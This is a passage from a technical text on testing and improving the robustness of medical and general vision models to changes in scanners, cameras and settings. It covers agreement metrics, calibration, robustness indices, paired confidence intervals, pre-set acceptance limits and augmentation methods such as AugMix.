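Dice = 2 × shared area / (first area + second area).

If the model marks 100 pixels as cancer on one scan and 80 on the other, and 72 pixels are marked on both, the score is 144/180, or 80%. Ryu and colleagues report both the average and the lowest score across the ten possible pairs of five scanners, because a hospital may own the worst pair.

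Their ordinary model, which had learned from two of the five scanners, averaged 84.9%, and its lowest pair scored 75.6%. The tissue was identical, so the disagreement came from scanning and from any small errors in alignment. The score doesn't show which of two answers was right. A model that marked everything as background would agree with itself perfectly, so Ryu and colleagues also measured accuracy on a separate dataset with labels. The 480 samples represent far fewer than 480 independent cases, because ten come from each slide.

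*Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025) found better agreement between scanners when three models graded prostate cancer from the same slides, scanned on a Hamamatsu, a Leica and a small Grundium scanner. The paper measures agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and which counts a two-grade disagreement four times as heavily as a one-grade disagreement. Averaged over pairs of scanners, kappa ranged from 0.905 to 0.956 across the three models. Most slides received identical grades, and most of the rest moved by one grade. A grade summarises a whole slide, so small local errors may cancel out, which they can't do when a model has to mark every pixel.

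Both results concern particular models, so a hospital still has to scan some of its own slides twice to find out how its model behaves. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) uses such pairs of scans to train models as well as to test them.

### Varying a real camera's settings

Nobody can return to the scenes in ImageNet and photograph them with another camera, so Baek and colleagues photographed the ImageNet pictures instead. For their dataset, ImageNet-ES, they showed 2,000 of the pictures on a screen in a dark room and photographed each one repeatedly, with two ceiling lamps on or off and with different combinations of ISO, shutter speed and aperture. The test half of the dataset used 27 manual combinations and five shots with auto-exposure, in which the camera chooses the settings. The whole dataset has 202,000 photographs.

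This is paired capture with one camera whose settings change, so it includes effects inside the camera that simulated corruption misses. These are some of the accuracies on the test half:

| Model | Original pictures | Auto-exposure | Average of 27 manual settings | Best manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1% | 51.4% | 58.1% | 83.8% |
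| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7% | 79.1% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

The accuracy of ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0 differed by less than 2 points on the original pictures but by 19 points with auto-exposure. OpenCLIP-h and DINOv2-g were equally accurate on the originals but differed by 5 points with auto-exposure.

The evidence from ImageNet-ES is mixed on whether robustness to simulated corruption carries over to real cameras. Baek and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with and without heavy digital alterations of the training images. The alterations raised its accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.0% to 57.4%, but its accuracy on ImageNet-ES went from 49.6% to 49.1%. A different ResNet-50, trained with the same kinds of alteration and more images, scored 53.3% with auto-exposure, compared with 32.2% for the ordinary ResNet-50 in the table. The additional images may explain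 some of that difference.

The most surprising result is that auto-exposure did worse than the average manual setting for the two weaker models. Baek and colleagues concluded that cameras choose settings that please people, and that a model may need different ones. This led to a method called Lens, which Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, describe. It works as follows:

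1. The camera photographs the scene with several settings.
2. The model classifies every photograph.
3. Lens keeps the photograph for which the model's highest predicted probability is largest.

If three exposures give top probabilities of 0.55, 0.62 and 0.91, Lens uses the third. Lens needs no labels and does not change the model. Taking all 27 photographs requires 2.41 seconds, but Lens can also choose from a smaller set.

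To test Lens, its developers made a second dataset, ImageNet-ES-Diverse, by photographing 1,000 printed pictures under six lighting conditions. They used prints instead of a screen because most real objects don't emit light. Averaged over 12 models, accuracy was 34.2% with auto-exposure and 59.8% with Lens. On the original ImageNet-ES, the corresponding figures were 59.8% and 85.6%.

As its developers acknowledge, Lens has an obvious weakness because a model can be confident and wrong, especially on shifted data. In *Measurement Plasticity*, Im, Lee and colleagues (2026) therefore choose photographs whose embeddings have statistics close to those of ordinary ImageNet pictures, then take a vote among the model's predictions for several of them. On ImageNet-ES-Diverse, this method reached 67.3% accuracy, compared with 61.1% for CLIP with Lens and 37.7% for CLIP with auto-exposure.

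### How the protocol can decide the result

All these gains over auto-exposure depend on how well auto-exposure did in the original photographs. Yuan and colleagues checked this by repeating the experiment in their small study of print size and zoom. They picked 20 of the 1,000 pictures at random and photographed new prints of them under five levels of light, with the same 27 manual settings. Their first set-up, with small prints and no zoom, followed the published description of ImageNet-ES-Diverse as closely as they could. The table gives average accuracy over 12 models, and its first row uses the released photographs of the same 20 pictures.

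| Set-up | Auto-exposure | Lens | Best single setting | Best setting for each case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released benchmark | 28.4% | 49.0% | 51.5% | 74.6% |
| Small prints, no zoom | 53.9% | 52.3% | 55.2% | 79.2% |
| Small prints, zoom | 60.9% | 59.5% | 60.5% | 81.3% |
| Large prints, no zoom | 86.3% | 85.1% | 86.7% | 94.7% |
| Large prints, zoom | 87.6% | 87.0% | 87.3% | 95.8% |

Lens beat auto-exposure by 20.6 points on the released photographs but did slightly worse than auto-exposure in all four new set-ups. In the first new set-up, Lens was about as accurate as on the released benchmark (52.3% against 49.0%), while auto-exposure's accuracy nearly doubled.

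With only 20 pictures, each accounts for 5 points, and photographs of the same picture under five lights aren't independent. Lens's deficits of 0.6 to 1.6 points therefore don't show that auto-exposure is better. But both comparisons use the same 20 pictures, so an unlucky choice of pictures can't easily explain why the 20-point advantage disappeared.

Yuan and colleagues don't know the cause. The released auto-exposure photographs look darker and blurrier than theirs. The original camera may have measured the light over a large white page with a small picture on it, and so darkened the whole photograph, including the picture, which is the only part the model is given. Checking this would require the uncropped photographs and their exposure data. The cameras, lamps and prints also differed.

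They also photographed four real objects (a toy-sized dog, a frog and two cars) under three lighting conditions. Auto-exposure scored 62.5% and Lens 51.4%. The test covered only 12 combinations of object and lighting, so it is weak evidence that the result holds beyond printed pictures.

Choosing the settings well could still help a lot, as the last column of the table shows. It gives the accuracy when someone who knows the right answers picks the best photograph for each picture, lighting condition and model. For small prints without zoom, this adds 25 points to auto-exposure. Some of that gain is luck, because the model gets 27 attempts, and even random guesses among the 200 classes would be right at least once in 13% of cases. In the new set-ups, the best single setting, chosen in hindsight, was at most 1.3 points better than auto-exposure. Most of the possible gain therefore depends on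 choosing a different setting for each case, and the model's confidence wasn't a good enough guide for that.

When a clinic compares two cameras, the result may reflect their settings more than the cameras themselves. This can happen if staff test the new camera with its factory settings in a bright room, and the old one with settings they have refined over years. They should photograph eyes as they would in routine use, keep the uncropped files and record every setting. If the result matters for a purchase, they should repeat part of the test in another room or with another operator.

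### What regulators ask for

Regulators' requirements on this point are general. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its Canadian and British counterparts published non-binding guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. Under these principles, developers should keep training and test data independent, considering possible sources of dependence that include data acquisition and site. Their test plans should also consider measurement inputs and the clinical environment, among other things. The EU AI Act, which is binding, requires in its 2024 version that high-risk systems be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings (Article 15). Their training and test data must also take account of the setting where people will use the system, as far as its purpose demands (Article 10). Neither article mentions scanners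 or cameras or prescribes a test design, so a developer who claims that a model works across devices has to decide what evidence would support the claim.

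## Judging the results beyond accuracy

A test on a new instrument can produce an excellent score even though the model has become unsafe to use. Suppose a model scores four diseased and four healthy eyes, and the clinic refers every patient whose score is above 0.5. A new scanner then lowers every score by 0.2:

| | Diseased eyes | Healthy eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Old scanner | 0.9, 0.75, 0.6, 0.55 | 0.45, 0.4, 0.3, 0.25 |
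| New scanner | 0.7, 0.55, 0.4, 0.35 | 0.25, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 |

On both scanners every diseased eye scores higher than every healthy one, so the AUC is 1.0. All eight decisions are right on the old scanner, but on the new one the clinic misses two of the four diseased eyes. A threshold of 0.3 would fix this, but the AUC doesn't show that the threshold needs to change. A calibration check does, because half of the eyes are diseased and the average score has fallen from 0.53 to 0.33.

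### The same slides on five scanners

Something similar happens with real scanners. In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) used five scanners to scan breast-cancer slides from 384 patients at one Stockholm hospital. They tested 14 encoders, 13 of them pretrained on pathology images. For each encoder, they trained small classifiers on TCGA slides to predict tumour grade and three routine markers, using ten random splits of the training data. Then they ran the classifiers on all five scans of every Stockholm slide.

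The AUCs were mostly similar across the five scanners, and the differences were within the confidence intervals. The exception was grade prediction, where most encoders had consistently lower AUCs on a small Grundium scanner. Overlapping intervals are weak evidence that the scanners are equivalent here, because the intervals don't account for all five scanners having recorded the same slides.

The predicted probabilities changed more. Thiringer and colleagues plotted each slide's probability on one scanner against its probability on another. The points would lie on the diagonal if the scanner made no difference, but for most pairs of scanners they deviated from it systematically. Two of the five scanners were the same Hamamatsu model, and their probabilities agreed almost perfectly, so the deviations between the other pairs aren't just noise from scanning a slide twice.

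Thiringer and colleagues call this a failure of calibration, but they compare predictions between scanners rather than with the patients' actual results, and they report no calibration errors. The comparison can still prove miscalibration, because the patients are the same on every scanner and so the true share of positive cases is too. If the average predicted probability is 40% on one scanner and 30% on another, at least one of those averages must be off by 5 percentage points or more, though the plots don't show which.

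The embeddings also differed between scanners. For each slide from one scanner, the team found the most similar embedding among the slides from another scanner and checked whether it came from the same physical slide. Between the small Grundium scanner and a Philips scanner, the match was correct for 81.8% of slides with the encoder CONCHv1.5, but for only 25.8% with Phikon-v2. A random choice would be correct 0.3% of the time.

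An encoder can have a small average distance between embeddings of the same slide on different scanners without being robust. A ResNet trained on ordinary photographs had the smallest distance, but it placed all slides close together, and its match rate was near the bottom. Its AUCs were also much lower than those of most other encoders.

### Scores for each instrument

For each instrument separately, developers should report the model's sensitivity (the share of diseased cases it finds) and specificity (the share of healthy cases it clears) at the threshold the clinic will use, along with its calibration. *Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts*, which compares ten pathology models, found that validation on a mixture of sources overestimates performance on a new source. The models still detected tumours well in whole slides, but they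 clearly got worse at classifying the tissue in small patches.

A larger drop appears in Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* They took 15 pretrained encoders and trained a simple classifier on each one's embeddings to recognise five types of white blood cell. The training images came from one automated microscope system. They then tested the classifiers on held-out images from that system and on three datasets from elsewhere, one of which people had photographed with a smartphone on a microscope. These are the macro F1 scores for five of the encoders:

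| Encoder | Held-out images | Matek | MLL23 | Raabin | Rank on MLL23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DinoBloom-L (blood cells) | 0.997 | 0.648 | 0.552 | 0.385 | 10 |
| Phikon (pathology) | 0.995 | 0.448 | 0.410 | 0.265 | 14 |
| RedDino (blood cells) | 0.994 | 0.544 | 0.704 | 0.450 | 1 |
| DINOv2-B (general) | 0.991 | 0.595 | 0.650 | 0.444 | 3 |
| CLIP-B/16 (general) | 0.981 | 0.387 | 0.386 | 0.337 | 15 |

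All 15 encoders scored at least 0.98 on the held-out images. On the other datasets they lost between 29% and 75% of that score (the abstract gives 34% to 72%). DinoBloom-L, the best on the held-out images, came tenth on MLL23. When Sharma and Tapadiva repeated the experiment using each dataset in turn for training, the best encoder on held-out images lost its lead in 8 of 12 cases.

The reordering is less surprising than the drop. All the encoders were almost perfect on the held-out test, so it gave little basis for ranking them. The test had about 3,000 images, so a difference of 0.002 between two encoders amounts to roughly six images.

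It's also hard to say how much of this is due to the microscopes, because the datasets come from different laboratories with different patients and staining. DinoBloom's developers had also pretrained it on all three outside datasets, but not on the one used to train the classifiers. Earlier exposure should, if anything, help an encoder on those datasets. In a separate experiment, training a general encoder on Matek images raised its score by 0.28 on Matek and by 0.15 on MLL23, which it hadn't seen. DinoBloom-L still did poorly on MLL23, so exposure doesn't explain its fall in any simple way, but Sharma and Tapadiva conclude that their four datasets can't separate the two effects. Image size also played some part, since they gave all encoders images 224 pixels wide, while DinoBloom's default is 518. At 518, it rose to the middle of the ranking.

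Calibration worsened sharply along with accuracy. The average expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.4 points on the held-out images to 35 points on the outside datasets, mostly because of overconfidence. Rescaling the confidence with held-out images from the original microscope lowered the error only to 32 points, because confidence on those images needed almost no correction.

Scores for each class can show what went wrong. On MLL23, the smaller DinoBloom-B recognised only 16% of lymphocytes and classified 57% as neutrophils, a cell type that is usually more common. A laboratory could look for that specific error, which it could not identify from an F1 of 0.55 alone.

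### Decisions that change

With paired captures, developers can also report how often the model's decision changes. In the earlier example of 200 eyes photographed with two cameras, 12 decisions went from right to wrong and 3 from wrong to right. Accuracy fell by 4.5 points, but the decision changed for 7.5% of the eyes. Some decisions would change even without a new camera, because no two photographs of an eye are identical. Photographing some eyes twice with the old camera would show how many. The two identical Hamamatsu scanners served the same purpose in the Stockholm experiment.

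Thiringer and colleagues measured agreement among the five scanners with Fleiss' kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa, which measures agreement between scanners corrected for chance, ranged from about 0.4 for Phikon-v2 on the marker HER2 to 0.85 for CONCHv1.5 on the marker ER. These values are hard to compare across tasks because kappa depends on the share of slides the model predicts to be positive. For example, if its predictions match on 90% of slides across two scanners and half are positive, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.80. If 8.8% are positive, the true share for HER2 in this dataset, chance agreement is 84% and kappa is 0.38. The percentage agreement is easier to interpret, but like the Dice scores between scanners, it should be reported with a measure of accuracy, such as sensitivity.

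Changes in both directions can even make accuracy rise while answers become less stable. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and slight blurring makes 5 right answers wrong and 7 wrong answers right. Accuracy goes up to 62%, but the blur has changed the outcome for 12 questions. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, report that mild corruption sometimes does raise accuracy in this way. Their test, Bench-C, has 849 multiple-choice questions about pictures, with 19 types of corruption at five severities. Averaged over all of these and over 13 models, the answers divide up as follows:

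| Answer on clean picture | Answer on corrupted picture | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 39.9% |
| Right | Wrong | 12.0% |
| Wrong | Right | 4.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 43.2% |

Accuracy fell by 7.2 points, from 52.0% to 44.7%, while 16.9% of answers switched between right and wrong. Every model lost accuracy on average, so any gains were limited to particular conditions. More severe corruption caused more answers to switch in both directions. Sui and colleagues interpret this as instability, which seems right, since a model that changes its answer because of corruption will sometimes choose the correct option.

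Sui and colleagues also looked for damage that leaves the answer unchanged. A model that was right with 90% confidence and is now right with 50% has lost most of its margin, though its accuracy is the same. This does happen, but among answers that stayed right, confidence fell by only about 2 points on average. All these figures probably overstate the effect on ordinary questions, because the researchers selected the 849 questions from a pool of 4,000 partly for how readily corruption changed the answers of three small models.

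A model whose accuracy drops a lot under corruption can still be the best choice. Qwen2.5-VL lost the most accuracy of the 13 models, 11.5 points, but at 55.2% it was still the most accurate on corrupted pictures.

### Intervals and retrained runs

An interval for the difference between two instruments should use the pairing. For the 200 eyes, let b be the 12 decisions that became wrong, c the 3 that became right, and n the number of eyes. The loss is (b − c)/n, or 4.5 points, and its standard error is

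√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(15 − 81/200) / 200, or 1.9 points.

The 95% interval runs from 0.8 to 8.2 points. Without the pairing, it would run from −0.2 to 9.2 and include a loss of zero.

For scores without a simple formula, such as F1 or ECE, they can use a paired bootstrap:

1. Draw as many cases as the test contains, at random and with replacement.
2. Compute the score for both instruments on the drawn cases, and take the difference.
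3. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

The same method can compare two models on one instrument. Sharma and Tapadiva used it on the 3,816 test images from MLL23 and found that RedDino led DinoBloom-L by 0.151, with an interval from 0.134 to 0.168. They drew individual images rather than whole patients because the datasets don't consistently identify patients. Cells from one patient's blood resemble each other, so the interval is probably too narrow. Developers who know which images come from the same patient should draw whole patients.

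These intervals describe one trained model, so they leave out the differences between random seeds. Developers should also retrain the model with several seeds and report the full range of results on each instrument. An average over seeds isn't enough, because the clinic will use only one of the trained models.

### The robustness index

Most of these measures require a finished model. Someone choosing a pretrained encoder may want to know earlier whether its embeddings reflect the disease more than the hospital. The robustness index estimates this from the nearest neighbours of each image's embedding. It counts two kinds:

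- SO neighbours have the same class as the image but come from another centre.
- OS neighbours have another class but come from the same centre.

The index is the total number of SO neighbours divided by the total of both kinds, SO/(SO + OS). It ignores neighbours that match the image in both respects or in neither, because they don't show whether class or centre brought them close. Take three tumour patches from hospital A, each with ten neighbours:

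| Patch | Tumour, hospital A | Tumour, hospital B (SO) | Normal, hospital A (OS) | Normal, hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

There are 3 SO and 2 OS neighbours, so the index is 3/5, or 0.6. A value near 1 means that class dominates, and a value near 0 means that the hospital does. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) presents an earlier index, which divides the number of same-class neighbours by the number of same-centre neighbours. That index can exceed 1, so its values aren't comparable with the newer index's.

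*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) introduced the newer index as part of PathoROB, a benchmark with 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. *Nature Communications* published the study in June 2026. All 20 foundation models tested had robustness deficits. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) reports that their index scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the PathoROB researchers work, reports that a patch's hospital could be identified from the embeddings with 88% to 98% accuracy. It also describes a classifier that confidently called a clearly malignant patch normal because it had learned to associate the patch's hospital with healthy tissue.

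Kömen and colleagues tried to correct the problem without retraining the encoders. They normalised the stain colours in the images and applied batch correction, which removes differences between centres from the embeddings. These corrections considerably reduced the risk of such errors, but even together they did not eliminate the loss of performance across centres.

### A margin for every image

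The third patch in the example contributes nothing to the index, because all its neighbours share both its class and its hospital. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, found that such patches are common in PathoROB's Camelyon data, which has 20,400 patches of tumour and normal tissue from two hospitals. PathoROB uses 11 neighbours on these data because that number works well for predicting the class, but the first SO or OS neighbour typically appears at around rank 149. Only 10% to 46% of patches affect the index, depending on the encoder, so the index compares encoders on different patches.

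Grisi and colleagues propose a margin called CRoMa, which searches as far as necessary to find the five nearest neighbours of each kind. If d_SO and d_OS are the average distances to them, then

CRoMa = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO).

With distances of 0.3 for OS and 0.2 for SO neighbours, the margin is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. A negative margin means that the hospital matters more than the disease for that patch. These are the results on Camelyon for five of the 20 encoders:

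| Encoder | Robustness index | Patches that affect the index | Median CRoMa | Patches with CRoMa of 0 or less | Mean CRoMa of worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.806 | 31% | 0.20 | 13% | −0.11 |
| CONCH | 0.662 | 36% | 0.20 | 23% | −0.20 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.478 | 20% | 0.11 | 35% | −0.35 |
| H-optimus-1 | 0.664 | 17% | 0.08 | 22% | −0.14 |
| Hibou-L | 0.013 | 12% | −0.44 | 99% | −0.66 |

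CONCH and H-optimus-1 have nearly the same index. The typical patch has a better margin with CONCH, but the worst patches have better margins with H-optimus-1. A hospital that worries most about occasional bad errors might therefore prefer H-optimus-1, but it could not see this difference from the index alone. For each of the 20 encoders, the worst tenth of patches had a negative average margin.

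CRoMa ranks encoders overall in nearly the same order as the index, with a rank correlation of 0.95 on Camelyon. A much simpler measure, how accurately the nearest neighbours identify a patch's hospital, gives nearly the same order in reverse (−0.94). CRoMa also gives a score for each image, which developers could use to find the kinds of tissue where the hospital dominates, though Grisi and colleagues haven't yet shown this in practice.

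There is good evidence that both measures predict how much accuracy a classifier loses. Grisi and colleagues trained classifiers on data in which they progressively strengthened the link between diagnosis and hospital. Encoders with a higher median CRoMa lost less accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 across three datasets, and the index predicted the loss about as well. The correlations for CRoMa were weaker, at 0.64 to 0.85, when the test images came from hospitals that weren't in the training data. Both measures require a centre label for every image and, like other comparisons between hospitals, they don't isolate the effect of the scanner.

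### What a high index does not prove

An encoder can be largely unaffected by the hospital and still be poor at the task. If an encoder captured only the difference between tumour and normal tissue, its index on Camelyon would be close to 1, but it would be useless for predicting a tumour's grade or mutations.

Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, compared ten encoders before and after fine-tuning, which raised their average index from 0.72 to 0.87. Before fine-tuning, GenBio-PathFM had the highest index, 0.886. On Patho-Bench, a collection of whole-slide tasks, it scored 54.0, about the same as Phikon-v2 (54.1), whose index was only 0.469. On another benchmark, predicting gene activity, it was the best of the ten unmodified encoders. So the index didn't show which tasks GenBio-PathFM would be good at.

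The reverse also occurs. Ebbert and Della Corte compared seven encoders on prostate tissue, testing how accurately the individual slide, rather than the hospital, could be identified from each encoder's embeddings. Accuracy was highest for HistoEncoder (90.3%), yet HistoEncoder was also the best at grading patches from slides left out of training, with 59.7% accuracy. Virchow2 scored lower on both tests, with 81.0% for identifying the slide and 47.2% for grading. The comparison used only nine slides, so the ranking could easily change with others, but a trace of the slide needn't prevent an encoder from being useful.

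A high index doesn't even guarantee stability across scanners. Virchow2 has one of the highest indices, but in the Stockholm experiment it was among the encoders whose neighbours changed most from scanner to scanner. Both results can hold because the index measures only whether tumour patches from different hospitals lie closer together than tumour and normal patches from the same hospital, which is a coarse distinction. The Stockholm slides all show breast cancer, and a shift too small to confuse tumour with normal tissue can still change which of them are neighbours.

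The index is therefore useful for narrowing a list of encoders, but the decision to use a model should depend on tests of the finished model on its own task and with the actual instrument.

### Limits set in advance

Developers should agree on what counts as a pass before they see any results, because it is easy afterwards to find reasons why a failed test doesn't matter. They should base the limits on the consequences for patients, such as how many missed cases the clinic would accept in exchange for faster screening. The unfavourable end of the 95% interval has to meet each limit, because otherwise a model could pass a small test by luck.

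In an invented example, staff at the retinal clinic photograph one eye of each of 1,000 patients with both the old and new cameras, and 250 of the eyes are diseased. They keep the old camera's threshold. When staff photographed eyes twice with the old camera, 3% of decisions changed, so the clinic allows 6% to change with the new one.

| Measure on the new camera | Limit | Result (95% interval) | Pass? |
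|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | At least 85% | 90.0% (86.3 to 93.7) | Yes |
| Specificity | At least 90% | 94.0% (92.3 to 95.7) | Yes |
| Loss of sensitivity from old camera, paired | At most 5 points | 4.0 points (0.7 to 7.3) | No |
| Decisions that change between cameras | At most 6% | 4.5% (3.2 to 5.8) | Yes |
| Expected calibration error | At most 5 points | 3.6 points (2.4 to 4.8) | Yes |
| Sensitivity of ten retrained runs | At least 85% in every run | 86% to 92% (range) | Yes |

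The model fails, although its sensitivity looks acceptable by itself. It detected 14 diseased eyes only in the old camera's photographs and 4 only in the new camera's, so the true loss in sensitivity could be more than 7 points. The clinic could run a larger test, but improving the model is probably cheaper, because if the loss really is 4 points, the test would need about 2,700 diseased eyes to show that it is below 5.

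## Training on altered and more varied data

Developers can often make a model more robust by training it on more varied images. They can collect photographs from more cameras, or use augmentation, in which software randomly alters existing training images and keeps their labels.

In the example with shape and texture, nothing in training favored either feature. Adding a different random amount to texture in each training image would make texture less reliable than shape. Training would then give shape more weight, and the model would make fewer errors with a camera that changes texture.

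### How AugMix works

A well-known method comes from Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*. It makes an altered copy of a picture in three steps:

1. Apply three separate chains of operations to the picture. Each chain has one to three randomly chosen operations, such as rotating the picture, shifting it or reducing its number of brightness levels.
2. Average the three results pixel by pixel, with random weights that add up to 1.
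3. Blend this average with the original in random proportions.

Suppose a pixel has brightness 100, and three short chains of image operations change it to 60, 140 and 200. Averaging these values with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gives 112. Blending 60% of the original with 40% of this average gives 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 112, or about 105. Mixing short chains adds variety while keeping the picture close to the original, whereas a long chain can make it unrecognisable.

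The training loss also penalises the model for answering differently on altered copies. Let y be the label, p the predicted probabilities for the original, and q₁ and q₂ those for two altered copies. Then

loss = L(p, y) + λ × JS(p, q₁, q₂).

L is the usual classification loss, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much the three predictions differ from their average, M = (p + q₁ + q₂)/3:

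JS = [KL(p, M) + KL(q₁, M) + KL(q₂, M)] / 3, with KL(p, M) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/Mᵢ).

The sum runs over the classes. Suppose the model predicts a 90% chance of disease from the original photograph of a diseased eye, and 80% and 40% from the altered copies. The average is 70% and JS is about 0.11. The usual loss, −ln 0.9, is also about 0.11, so with λ = 1 the penalty roughly doubles the total loss. If all three predictions were 90%, the penalty would be zero.

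AugMix reduced a ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) on ImageNet-C from 80.6% to 68.4%, and its error on clean images from 23.9% to 22.4%. Most of the benefit seems to come from variety. On CIFAR-10-C, the corrupted version of CIFAR-10, the error was 26.9% with ordinary training. Random chains of augmentations without mixing reduced it to 17.0%, mixing them reduced it to 13.1%, and adding the Jensen-Shannon term reduced it to 11.2%. AugMix also improved calibration on corrupted images.

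Newer training methods have improved on these results. *Suppress and Diversify* reports that AugMix lowered a ResNet-50's mCE only from 76.7% to 72.8%, while a modern training recipe, with stronger augmentation and better optimisation, lowered it to 66.5%. ConvNeXt-base, a newer and larger network trained with such a recipe, had an mCE of 53.6%.

### What augmentation adds to pretrained models

Large pretrained models can also benefit from training on altered images. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six models from the CLIP and DINOv2 families with nine kinds of alteration, including JPEG compression, noise and changes in brightness. The alterations often changed the embeddings substantially, and classification accuracy fell roughly in proportion to how far the embeddings spread. Glass blur lowered the accuracy of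 one ImageNet classifier by 9.4%. Fine-tuning the models to keep their embeddings stable under such alterations made them more robust without making them less useful for other tasks.

When Ramos and colleagues added colour changes and blur to the training of a vision-language encoder, the traces of image processing in its embeddings became much weaker. The traces of camera make and settings weakened less, and less consistently. Something besides augmentation must also affect how strong the processing traces are, because SigLIP, another vision-language encoder, carries weaker traces of JPEG compression than similar models even though its training included no heavy augmentation.

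Stronger augmentation can also do harm, depending on the stage of training. *Self-supervised Pretraining of Cell Segmentation Models* (2026) used strong changes in brightness and contrast during pretraining. Using intense augmentation during fine-tuning as well made the model worse both on validation data and on datasets it had not trained on. The final fine-tuning setup varied brightness by only 5% in either direction and inverted some images.

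### Imitating an instrument

AugMix uses general-purpose alterations, but a developer who knows how instruments differ can imitate those differences. Suppose the noise in the retinal clinic's photographs has a standard deviation of 2 brightness levels, and that of cameras on the market goes up to 8. For each training image, software can pick a random noise level between 2 and 8 and add enough noise to reach it, using the same calculation as in the corruption tests.

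To imitate a camera, the software should randomly choose one set of properties for each image, such as noise, white balance, sharpening and JPEG quality, and apply them in the order a camera would. For example, it might multiply every red value in one image by 0.9 and every red value in the next by 1.15. Choosing a new multiplier for each pixel would produce coloured noise rather than a consistent colour shift. The main weakness, as in testing, is that the imitation includes only the differences the developers thought of.

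Software can imitate a different stain on a microscope slide by separating the image into the contributions of the two dyes, randomly strengthening or weakening each, and recombining them. Stain normalisation instead converts every slide to one standard colouring before the model classifies it.

Tellez, Litjens and colleagues (2019) compared the two approaches in *Quantifying the effects of data augmentation and stain color normalization*. They trained small networks for four tasks, such as finding dividing cells, on slides from one Dutch hospital. They tested the networks on nine sets of slides with different colouring, nearly all from other laboratories. They ran every combination of methods and tasks five times, training 760 networks in total. The table shows the average and lowest AUC over the nine test sets for five of the combinations. All five also included rotation, blur, noise and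 changes in brightness and contrast.

| Colour augmentation | Normalisation | Average AUC | Lowest AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.716 | 0.177 |
| None | By neural network | 0.933 | 0.869 |
| Light stain changes | None | 0.949 | 0.879 |
| Light stain changes | By neural network | 0.946 | 0.862 |
| None | Conversion to greyscale | 0.939 | 0.851 |

Without colour augmentation or normalisation, the networks trained to find cancer in lymph nodes had an AUC of 0.177 on slides from Utrecht. Random scores would give 0.5, so the networks mostly gave healthy tissue higher scores than cancer. They had presumably learnt a link between colour and cancer that was reversed in the Utrecht slides.

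Augmentation and normalisation each fixed most of this, and using both was no better than augmentation alone. Augmentation also adds no work after training, while normalising one large slide took between 22 minutes and more than three and a half hours, depending on the method. Augmentation reduced performance on slides from the home hospital by an average of less than 1%.

The best strength depended on the type of augmentation. Light stain changes ranked above strong ones, but strong general changes in hue and saturation did better than light ones. Without normalisation, the AUC on one set of lymph-node slides was 0.955 with strong hue and saturation changes and 0.888 with light ones.

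These networks learned from scratch on one hospital's slides, so augmentation was almost their only source of colour variation. A foundation model already trained on slides from many hospitals probably benefits less from augmentation. *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features* (Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues, 2026) tested such models on three pathology datasets and found that performance still dropped on outside data. Bøe and colleagues then trained an adapter, a small addition to the model's weights, with strong augmentation. The resulting embeddings showed fewer signs of which dataset an image came from, but the paper concludes only that these embeddings "may" be more robust.

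### Why the gains can be narrow

Training with one kind of damage can make a model worse at handling another. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise of random strength. They also trained a series of networks on every available corruption except the one used for testing. These are the accuracies, averaged over severities:

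| Test images | Ordinary training | Noise only | All other corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 95.5% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 93.4% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 89.8% | 93.7% |
| JPEG compression | 80.1% | 90.8% | 88.1% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 90.6% |
| Reduced contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 90.2% |

Yin and colleagues explain the pattern by frequency. High-frequency information is the differences between nearby pixels, such as fine texture, and low-frequency information is the gradual changes across the picture. Random noise obscures fine texture more than it obscures large areas of light and dark, so a model trained with noise learns to rely on the large areas. It then performs well under other damage to fine detail, but less well under fog and reduced contrast, which mainly change the low frequencies. For the retinal clinic, this suggests that training with noise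 could help with dim photographs but hurt when a dirty lens spreads haze over the picture.

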